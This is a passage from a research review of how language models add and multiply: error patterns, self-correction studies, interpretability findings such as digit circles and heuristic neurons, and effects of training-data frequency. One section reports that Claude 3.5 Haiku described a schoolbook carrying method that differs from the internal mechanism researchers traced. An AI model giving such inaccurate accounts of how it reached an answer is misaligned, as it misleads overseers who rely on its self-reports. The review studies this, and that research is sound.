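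This rules out some explanations, such as a model that adds correctly up to a certain point and then loses the method, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. The neighbour-checker makes only close-carry errors, and because the digits are random, its errors are also scattered almost randomly along the sum. It would still give the same wrong answer every time it was given the same sum. Bie and colleagues tested whether errors are independent between columns. They don't report giving a model the same sum repeatedly, which would test independence between attempts.

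The direction of the errors is more informative, because the neighbour-checker only misses carries, while Bie and colleagues' models also often added carries that weren't due, such as answering 693 instead of 593. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same with Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and identified more precisely when it happened.

For each digit of the answer, they calculated what they call the carry potential, which is the sum of everything to the right of that digit's column, written so that the whole-number part is the carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, it is 1.02, because 47 + 55 is 102. Errors were common when the potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two.

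Wen and colleagues explain this by assuming that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down. They fitted a standard deviation of about 0.05 to the errors. The table applies that figure to the hundreds digit of three sums from this report. This is only an illustration, because the figure comes from Qwen3-4B adding longer numbers.

| Sum | Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted chance of a wrong carry |
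|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 362 + 231 | 0.93 | 0 | 8% |
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 1 | almost 0% |

The formula explained about 80% of the variation in error rates. This fits a noisy estimate better than a rule that checks only the next column, since that rule would fail only when the potential is between 1 and 1.1. Guessing whenever the next column adds up to 9, which Baeumel and colleagues proposed for Mistral and Gemma, is harder to exclude because it would also produce errors on both sides of the threshold.

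Borderline carries may also explain why models don't seem to find carrying hard in the way children do. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on pairs of word problems that differed in one respect. In some pairs, both problems had the same answer, but only one required a carry or a borrow. Children find that one harder, partly because they have to hold the carry in memory. Only one of 23 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference between the two kinds of problem.

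The same models shared two other weaknesses with children. One was that they did worse at finding Bob's number when told that Alice "has 3 more apples than Bob" than when told that Bob "has 3 fewer apples than Alice". The word "more" is misleading in the first version because the models had to subtract. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 72% with the misleading word and 90% without it, while its accuracy was 99.6% both with and without carries.

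A score of 99.6% is too high to show a carry effect. Four small LLaMA 2 models lost about 5 to 7 points on problems with carries when they answered immediately, so a weak effect is possible. But those results combine all carries, and in Wen and colleagues' account, a model should have little trouble with a column that adds up to 15. By contrast, for a person adding from right to left, carrying from 15 takes the same work as carrying from 10.

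### Written steps and tools

The models in *AI-rithmetic* are more than a year old. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer ones on 44 kinds of number problem, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and picking out digits, but it doesn't sort the errors by type.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 50% |
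| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 93% | 63% |
| Gemini 3, extended thinking | 86% | 85% |

With extended thinking, Gemini 3 lost almost no accuracy on longer numbers, but it used 21 times as many tokens as with minimal thinking. Written steps give a model somewhere to store its carries, so this is what we'd expect if the model had learned a method but couldn't apply it all at once. However, Gemini probably wrote some steps even with minimal thinking, because its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, far more than a number alone needs.

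The partial scores suggest that many of the failures weren't small slips. A close-carry error usually leaves most of the answer intact. On the longer numbers, though, GPT-5.4 got 40% of answers completely right and 65% of digits right, so only about 42% of the digits in its wrong answers were correct. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure is about 24%. The problems are too mixed for these figures to show what went wrong instead.

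These results also need caution. Ni reports that Gemini 3 with minimal thinking answered only 26% of GSM-Symbolic questions correctly, although GPT-4o had scored 95% on questions with new names and numbers two years earlier. An error in Ni's set-up, perhaps in extracting the answers, seems more likely than such a large decline.

Tools nearly remove the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% at every length. The few remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying its output wrongly. This is useful to anyone who needs correct sums, but it shows only that the model can choose a suitable program, which is different from being able to add without one.

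### Multiplication

Models make different errors when they multiply. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had five small models compute 16,991 products without written steps, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Carry potential did not explain the errors well. In long multiplication, a column adds several products, so carries are larger and errors have more sources.

The most surprising result was that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the right parity, meaning it was odd or even like the correct digit. For 23 × 47 = 1,081, an answer of 1,061 would keep the parity of the tens digit, while 1,071 wouldn't. The model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the right parity. Choosing wrong digits at random would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the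 right one.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 29% |

The effect was strong in one model, weaker in two related ones, and absent in the other families. Llama and Gemma were much less accurate, so they may have been close to guessing. But low accuracy alone didn't remove the effect in Qwen3.5-2B, which got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, while 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity.

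Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than its exact value. The smaller Qwen3.5 model solved more problems overall, so better parity tracking doesn't correspond to higher accuracy. In the two highest columns, which only the largest products reach, 64% and 85% of errors were off by one, more like the errors in addition.

Language models also make errors where a person would not expect them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a result by Gambardella and colleagues that models can often give the first digit of a product but fail to give the last. The last digit is far easier to work out on paper, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the first can depend on every digit of both.

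Wrong answers also tend to share most of their digits with the right one, though they are not always close to it in value. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add several numbers at once. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they describe 633 or 823 as more likely errors than 834. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

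This pattern of errors is compatible with column arithmetic, in which one slip can change the answer by 200 without changing its other digits. It is more surprising in Llama 3 8B, which writes any number up to 999 as a single token rather than digit by digit. The pattern counts against the idea that the model represents numbers by their approximate size, because most errors would then be small.

### Do models correct their own errors?

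A slip should usually disappear when the model repeats the step. But checking helps only if the model detects that something is wrong.

Whether models notice an error seems to depend on where it appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that models corrected an error more often in a user's message than when the same error appeared in what looked like their own earlier output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the "blind spot", a measure of this gap, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, so most of these failures occurred because the models didn't start checking, not because they couldn't correct the error. The tests weren't limited to arithmetic.

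Small models can also check arithmetic superficially. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four small models judge worked solutions that contained sums such as 5 + 8. The models relied heavily on whether the numbers in the solution agreed with each other. This check would miss a wrong result if the solution repeats it in the final answer.

Asking a model to recheck its answer helps little. In Wen and colleagues' study, it led Qwen3-4B to correct only 0.08% of its wrong digits. They also report a six-point drop in overall accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the model changing almost nothing. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) first used a simple classifier on a model's internal state to identify steps that were probably wrong. Asking the model to recheck those steps corrected up to 11% of the errors without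 making any correct step wrong.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three small models could be trained to correct their own mistakes when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The models learned from worked solutions with inserted mistakes, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training rewarded the models only for recognising and correcting the mistakes, not for producing them.

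The researchers tried to make the inserted mistakes realistic. For multiplication, they included wrong carries from columns that add up to 9 or 10, and their program could reproduce at least 95% of the mistakes that each kind of model actually made. Even so, accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku, two models gained about ten points and the third did not improve.

To find out why, they gave the trained models two kinds of unfinished solution. Some ended in a mistake they had inserted, and others in a mistake that a model trained only on correct solutions had made.

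| Model and task | Recognised inserted mistakes | Recognised real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted mistakes in multiplication but only 40% of the real ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the same wrong result. Changing the temperature made little difference.

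Of the mistakes it recognised, Qwen2.5 corrected nearly all the inserted ones but only about half of the real ones. This is some of the best evidence on whether a model's mistakes are slips, meaning random errors on steps it can usually do. If the real mistakes were slips, Qwen2.5 should have corrected nearly all of those it recognised too. Copying the mistake from the text above can't be the whole explanation, because the inserted mistakes were equally visible. Real mistakes seem to happen mostly at steps that are hard for this model, so it often fails there again.

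Wu, Kapur and colleagues think reinforcement learning works better for teaching self-correction partly because it lets a model practise on its own mistakes, which differ from inserted ones. They didn't train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

### Slips, bugs and errors of another kind

| | Human slip | Human bug | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More steps or distraction | A type of problem that the wrong rule can't handle | Columns that make 9 or 10; numbers that divide awkwardly into tokens |
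| Location | Any step | Where the wrong rule applies | Often a borderline carry; always the fourth digit in one case |
| Repeatability | Low | Often high, but many pupils switch between bugs | Rarely tested; high for many of Qwen2.5's errors in multiplication |
| Size | Often one digit | Whatever the rule gives | Often one digit, sometimes the whole answer |
| Repair on checking | Usually works | Fails if the person uses the same method | Often fails, unless something prompts the model to doubt the step |
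| Stated method | Correct | Often the wrong rule | Often correct for other procedures, but the studies of these sums didn't ask |

Close-carry errors are the most like slips. They are small, leave the rest of the answer mostly intact, and a mistake at one carry does little to predict a mistake at the next. But they arise differently. Someone adding from right to left already knows whether a carry has come in, so a column total of 10 is no more doubtful than one of 15. A model that writes the leading digit first has to predict the carry before it has written the digits that determine it. If a model repeats the same close-carry errors when the prompt changes in harmless ways, the errors are more like bugs than they appear.

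GPT-3.5's fourth-digit error resembles the bugs in pupils' subtraction. Anyone who knew how the tokenizer divides a number could predict which sums would go wrong and at which digit, but not which digit the model would write. Similarly, the pupils got stuck in the same places but improvised different repairs. A pupil's bug usually comes from a gap in the lessons about subtraction, whereas GPT-3.5's error came from the way the software presented the numbers.

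Misalignment errors are harder to classify. A person can lose their place in a long row of digits, and would count it as a slip. But when two numbers of equal length are written on paper, a shift is easy to see because one number extends past the other. Many people would also notice that 5,679,006 is far too large to be the sum of two six-digit numbers, much as the "critics" in Repair Theory reject implausible answers. The link with token length suggests that the cause is specific to language models, even if the errors look like human ones.

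Some errors resemble neither the slips nor the bugs found in studies of children. No such slip or bug would make a wrong digit keep its parity nine times out of ten, and no pupil answers a 50-digit sum with thousands of digits. Qwen3.5-2B's parity errors are too regular to be noise spread evenly over the digits, but they don't fit a wrong version of long multiplication either. They suggest that the model finds digits by some method other than the written one taught in schools, but we can't identify that method from the answers alone.

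## Inside networks that do arithmetic

Two networks can give the same answer to every test sum but use different methods. A network that had memorised the answer to every three-digit sum would score 100% on such sums, as would one that added flawlessly. But only the second would have to represent quantities such as column totals and carries, which researchers can look for if they have a copy of the network.

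### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict a property such as the tens digit of an input number from the vector that a transformer computes for a token. If the probe works on input numbers it wasn't trained on, the vector contains that information, but the network may not use it. A flexible probe that can read both digits of a column could also learn to add them itself, so a correct sum from the probe wouldn't show that the network had computed it.

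An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some of its internal values during the computation and see whether the answer changes as expected. In ablation, they delete a component's contribution or replace it with an average. In patching, they copy values from one problem into another. If copying values from 36 + 59 into 21 + 59 changes the answer from 80 to 95, those values encoded the first number.

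Levy and Geva could read the digits of numbers inside language models much more reliably than they could change them. Their probes treated each digit as one of ten positions on a circle. On numbers not used in training, the probes read every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. They then gave Llama problems such as 375 + 0 and moved one digit halfway round its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. This produced exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, and about half the results were close. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time, so the circles do affect the answer. But Llama probably also stores the digits in another form, or had already passed some of the information on before the change.

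### A network that memorised first and generalised later

The most complete account of a network's method comes from modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%, a kind of delayed generalisation called grokking.

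The method that the network had learned places each number on a circle, and it works the same way on the 12-hour clock. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, the position of 2. The network has no direct way to add angles. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

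cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1; for 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a small error could change the outcome. Adding the scores from another circle, on which each hour is a turn of 150°, makes the result much safer:

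| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer leads by 0.13 with one circle and by 1 with two. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. Removing any one of them made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its prediction error by 70%. This evidence is unusually strong because it shows that the network needs the circles and little else.

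After finding the circles, the researchers tracked how they formed by removing all five from copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network was memorising its training pairs without using the circles. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the circles, but its score on unseen pairs hardly moved. That score rose only in the last phase, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, seems to have caused this shift, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

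Anyone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of a general method was already in place. Perfect scores can also mislead, since two networks that achieve them may use different methods. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later studies found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. Theorists have since begun to explain how training turns random weights into circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, analyses this process in two-layer networks.

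### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, but some seem to use circles too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and along a line, which makes a helix when combined with a circle.

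The sum 36 + 59 is an example. On the circle that repeats every 10, each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each increase of 1 is a turn of only 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on this circle that a small error would give 94 or 96, but the circle of 10 rules those out because they don't end in 5.

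To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in a mathematical helix instead of the model's own values for the first number. In GPT-J, patching in the model's own values raised the score of the right answer by 8.3. The helix raised it by 7.2, and an ordinary curve with as many terms raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting everything the layer held about the number.

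The researchers suggest that circles protect against noise. A straight line also fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% of them right.

The researchers could see the two input helices and the helix for their sum, but they couldn't find the calculation that combines the first two into the third. The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, although Llama is by far the most accurate at these sums, getting 98% right. Llama may also use other methods.

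### Many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), however, concluded that some of the same models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than following a general algorithm. The study examined individual neurons, the units within each layer that each output a single number. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are favoured by both, and a few more rules can single out 158.

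Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a rule that people can recognise. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and usually by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other rules still contributed to the right answer.

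The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, its neurons gave the right answer slightly less support, either because they didn't respond when they should have or because they responded too weakly. A shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right.

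The helix and the bag of rules may be two descriptions of one mechanism. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be using the helix's circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to a range of sums could be using the line or the circle with period 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves, they kept roughly 75% of the performance. The two papers differ more on whether to call the result an algorithm than on what the neurons do.

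### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how it adds 36 and 59. One route combines something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for adding 6 and 9 leads to an answer ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

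Combining a rough size with an exact last digit requires no carrying. The answer is right if the approximate route is less than 5 off, and wrong by exactly 10 if it is further off. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74% were 10 too high or 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected failed carries, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits called for a carry. GPT-J is a different model, so this is only a hint that it uses the same method.

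When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Claude learned to describe addition from people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process. Its description is therefore poor evidence of its method, at least for an answer it gave immediately.

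The last-digit feature was also active outside explicit sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one case, the text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, in 1995, so the year's last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the same small rule in very unfamiliar contexts, which memorised sums would not explain.

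Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

### The pressure to carry

Wen and colleagues, whose formula fits the carry errors of Qwen3-4B, also looked for the cause of those errors inside the model.

The formula depends on the carry potential, Φ, of each column. If *r*₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total in the one after that, and so on, then

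Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and its whole-number part, 1, is the carry. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the full sum, 651.

In Wen and colleagues' noisy quantisation model, the network gets the carry by rounding down a slightly inaccurate estimate of Φ. When Φ is 1.51, the estimate would have to be off by about half a unit to give the wrong carry, which would almost never happen with the fitted standard deviation of 0.05. When Φ is 1.02, as in 147 + 255, a small error is enough, so wrong carries are most common when Φ is near a whole number.

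The standard deviation rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers would give the wrong carry about 5% of the time.

Wen and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, so asking again would produce the same mistake, as with the attention errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe.

The researchers compared the model's final-layer states for columns with the same digit total. These states lay roughly along a path, in order of carry potential, with most of the errors in the gaps where the carry changes. The researchers then pushed four example states along the path. Two wrong answers, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, became right after small pushes, while two right answers, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, needed larger pushes to change. This is limited evidence about how the model works out the carry,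 because the pushes ran from states in which the model writes 4 to states in which it writes 5, and in the last layer such a push is bound to change the digit eventually. An intervention in an earlier layer would be stronger evidence.

The fitted noise also seems too small to explain all the errors. With random digits, a standard deviation of 0.05 should make about 4% of digits wrong, so Qwen3-4B should get roughly two-thirds of ten-digit sums right. It got only 28% right. Either the fit underestimates the noise or many of the errors have another cause.

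The pattern also appears in other models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It appeared in a small network trained only on addition too, but partway through its training. Once the network was fully trained, its states for different digits were more clearly separated, so more training may remove the blur. The formula doesn't apply to multiplication. When Qwen3.5-2B gets a digit wrong there, the digit still tends to be odd or even as it should be. Bolton and colleagues think this may come from periodic representations like those on the helix. A circle that repeats every 2 numbers would preserve whether a digit is odd or even, but they haven't yet looked inside the model.

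### The right digit behind a wrong one

If a network contains the right digit when it writes a wrong one, its failure looks more like one of performance than of competence. Wen and colleagues' probes could read the right digit from Qwen3-4B's last layer with 95% accuracy, but the model is usually right, so that figure doesn't show how often the probes succeed when it fails. The researchers also replaced the model's digits with a probe's reading of the right ones. This corrected 32% of the wrong digits, which is a better guide to the probes' success when the model fails.

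They also built a program that corrects the model's digits using two signals further from the answer. One probe reads the last digit of the column total, and another the carry potential. In the example with 651, the probes should give 5 and about 1.5, so the digit should be 6. If the model writes a different digit, the program replaces it. When the potential is within 0.1 of a whole number, the program accepts a digit that fits either carry.

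| | Digits right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | – | – |
| Correction, strict | 87.3% | 44% | 94% |
| Correction, with a tolerance of 0.1 | 89.6% | 30% | 98% |

In a further test, the researchers gave the strict version the true carry, and 96% of digits were correct. When they gave it the true column total instead, only 90.5% were correct. The model therefore adds single columns fairly reliably but estimates the carry less reliably.

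Wen and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the correct information even when it writes the wrong digit. Their results support this for a substantial minority of errors, but in most of the others the estimate was probably wrong too, so there was no better answer to recover. Even in the successful cases, the researchers had trained the probes on thousands of correct answers, and the model has no such guide to which of its signals are reliable.

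Other work from 2025 also suggests that models can compute a result without using it to check their answers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan identified wrong steps from a model's internal state, but rechecking fixed few of them. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a reason why small models check so superficially. In the four models they studied, checking happened mainly in the middle layers, before later layers had finished working out the sum.

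### Can partial rules make a general method?

A method can consist of partial rules and still be general, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast a collection of rules with a robust algorithm. The network that learned modular addition adds up the scores from five circles, none of which is reliable alone, and gets the right answer for nearly every pair it was not trained on. Children who learn long addition also memorise a table of one-digit sums. Generality depends on whether the rules cover every case and whether the same rules still work on new ones.

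A hundred rules, one for each pair of digits, are enough to give the last digit of the sum of any two numbers, however long, so rules about last digits do well on this test. Rules about ranges do badly, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 1,160. A model that relied on such neurons would need new ones for every range, and in that respect it would be like the memoriser.

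A model that writes one digit at a time can avoid this problem by applying the same rules in every column. Qwen3-4B seems to do something like this, since Wen and colleagues found similar structures at all the positions they examined except the two ends. Adding each column plus the carry from the right works for sums of any length, but the model is limited by how precisely it estimates the carry. Each extra decimal place of carry potential brings it closer to long addition, much as checking each extra column does for a model that looks at neighbouring columns.

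Gaps in the rules are harder to judge. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even might not respond to 226. If such gaps are scattered at random, the procedure is noisy but repeats its errors on the same inputs. If they fall mostly on numbers that were rare in training, the method depends on how familiar the numbers are and isn't robust. Nikankin and colleagues' results fit both possibilities.

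### From one-step sums to written steps

All these networks answered without writing out any working. A model that writes out long addition from the right doesn't have to estimate the carry potential, so the noise Wen and colleagues describe should matter much less. The model must still find the right digits to copy at each step, and none of these studies examined this.

The small rules are more likely to carry over. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9 but also supplied the 9 to later features that produced 27. Longer problems require many such intermediate results. However, this is one example in a fairly small model from 2024, and most of the other models are even smaller. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the leading closed models, because probes and patches require access to a network's internal values.

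Claude gave its inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 after the answer, when it could no longer affect the result, so the inaccuracy isn't a reason to doubt written steps in general. Steps written before an answer can affect it, because the model reads them back. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the text, which doesn't require access to the network's internals. If the model uses a written carry, changing it from 1 to 0 should lower the next digit by one. If the digit stays right, the model must have worked it out in some other way.

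## Whether success follows the training data

Researchers can also compare a model's successes with its training data. If a model depends on familiarity, it should do better on problems whose wording, numbers or answers were common in that data than on equally hard problems with rarer ones. Long multiplication works the same way for 23 as for 24, so a model that has learned it shouldn't do better with 24 just because people write that number more often.

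Testing this prediction reveals only some wrong methods. A memoriser that had seen only some sums would get the common ones right and the rare ones wrong. But the neighbour-checker's accuracy wouldn't depend on how common a sum was, because it gets 147 + 255 wrong however often those numbers appeared in training. Equal accuracy on common and rare problems therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons robustly.

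### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested the prediction on GPT-J-6B, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appears in that text, then gave the model addition and multiplication problems. In each problem, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Each prompt included two worked examples.

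GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the tenth that appeared most often in its training data than when it was among the tenth that appeared least often. For addition, it answered 88% correctly and the gap was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers had appeared millions of times.

The 78-point gap probably reflects difficulty as well as frequency. Small and round numbers such as 2 and 10 are very common in ordinary text and also the easiest to multiply by. The numbers 23 and 24 are a fairer comparison, and GPT-J's accuracy was still more than 20 points higher with 24, the more common of the two. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that other differences between the numbers may contribute.

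Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix, which it seems to use to add any two numbers below 100. So a model can have a fairly general way of adding and still do worse on rarer numbers.

### Ciphers and other simple tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that because language models learn by predicting internet text, they should do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is likely text. This should hold even for tasks whose correct method does not involve probability.

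One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest, because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though undoing a shift of 1 twice undoes a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and under 3% on the other 22.

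These scores count only perfect sentences, which can make a small difference in accuracy look large. In a sentence of 40 letters, an error rate of 0.5% per letter would give a score of 82%, and an error rate of 9% would give about 2%. But this doesn't explain the gap in GPT-4's scores, because it was hardly decoding the messages with a shift of 10 at all. Its answers to them were an average of 68.4 single-character edits away from the right ones, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13, and one was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

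Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| GPT-4's task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Form a word from one letter of each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order may be harder in itself, since people also learn the alphabet forwards. To check this, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers, because ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text. It scored 82% and 80%, respectively, so sorting in reverse isn't always harder for it.

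Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. On a cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of those with unlikely, scrambled words. It also tended to replace unlikely words with likely ones. In a sentence about people building a bridge of their "owl", for example, it wrote "own" instead.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

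For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, so the second factor can change the answer only when the decoder is uncertain. Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in that sentence. Then "own" is 50 times more likely overall.

It makes sense for a noisy decoder to favour likely answers, because most messages make sense, and people do something similar when they read past a typing error. A correct but noisy method could therefore explain the effect of the answer's probability. The collapse on uncommon shifts is much harder to explain that way, though GPT-4 might have done better if it had written out its steps, which McCoy and colleagues mostly didn't ask it to do. They claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that the models can't do them.

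### The effect in a reasoning model

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on some of the same tasks. The difference in performance between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview was almost perfect at forming words from either first or second letters.

The difference returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but did better with 13 when the sentence was unlikely. It also used far more tokens when a task involved the second letters of words rather than the first, despite equal accuracy. We'd expect this if o1-preview had a general method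 but could take a quicker route on familiar tasks.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favour likely text when writing its chain of thought or choosing between possible solutions.

### New questions for an old test

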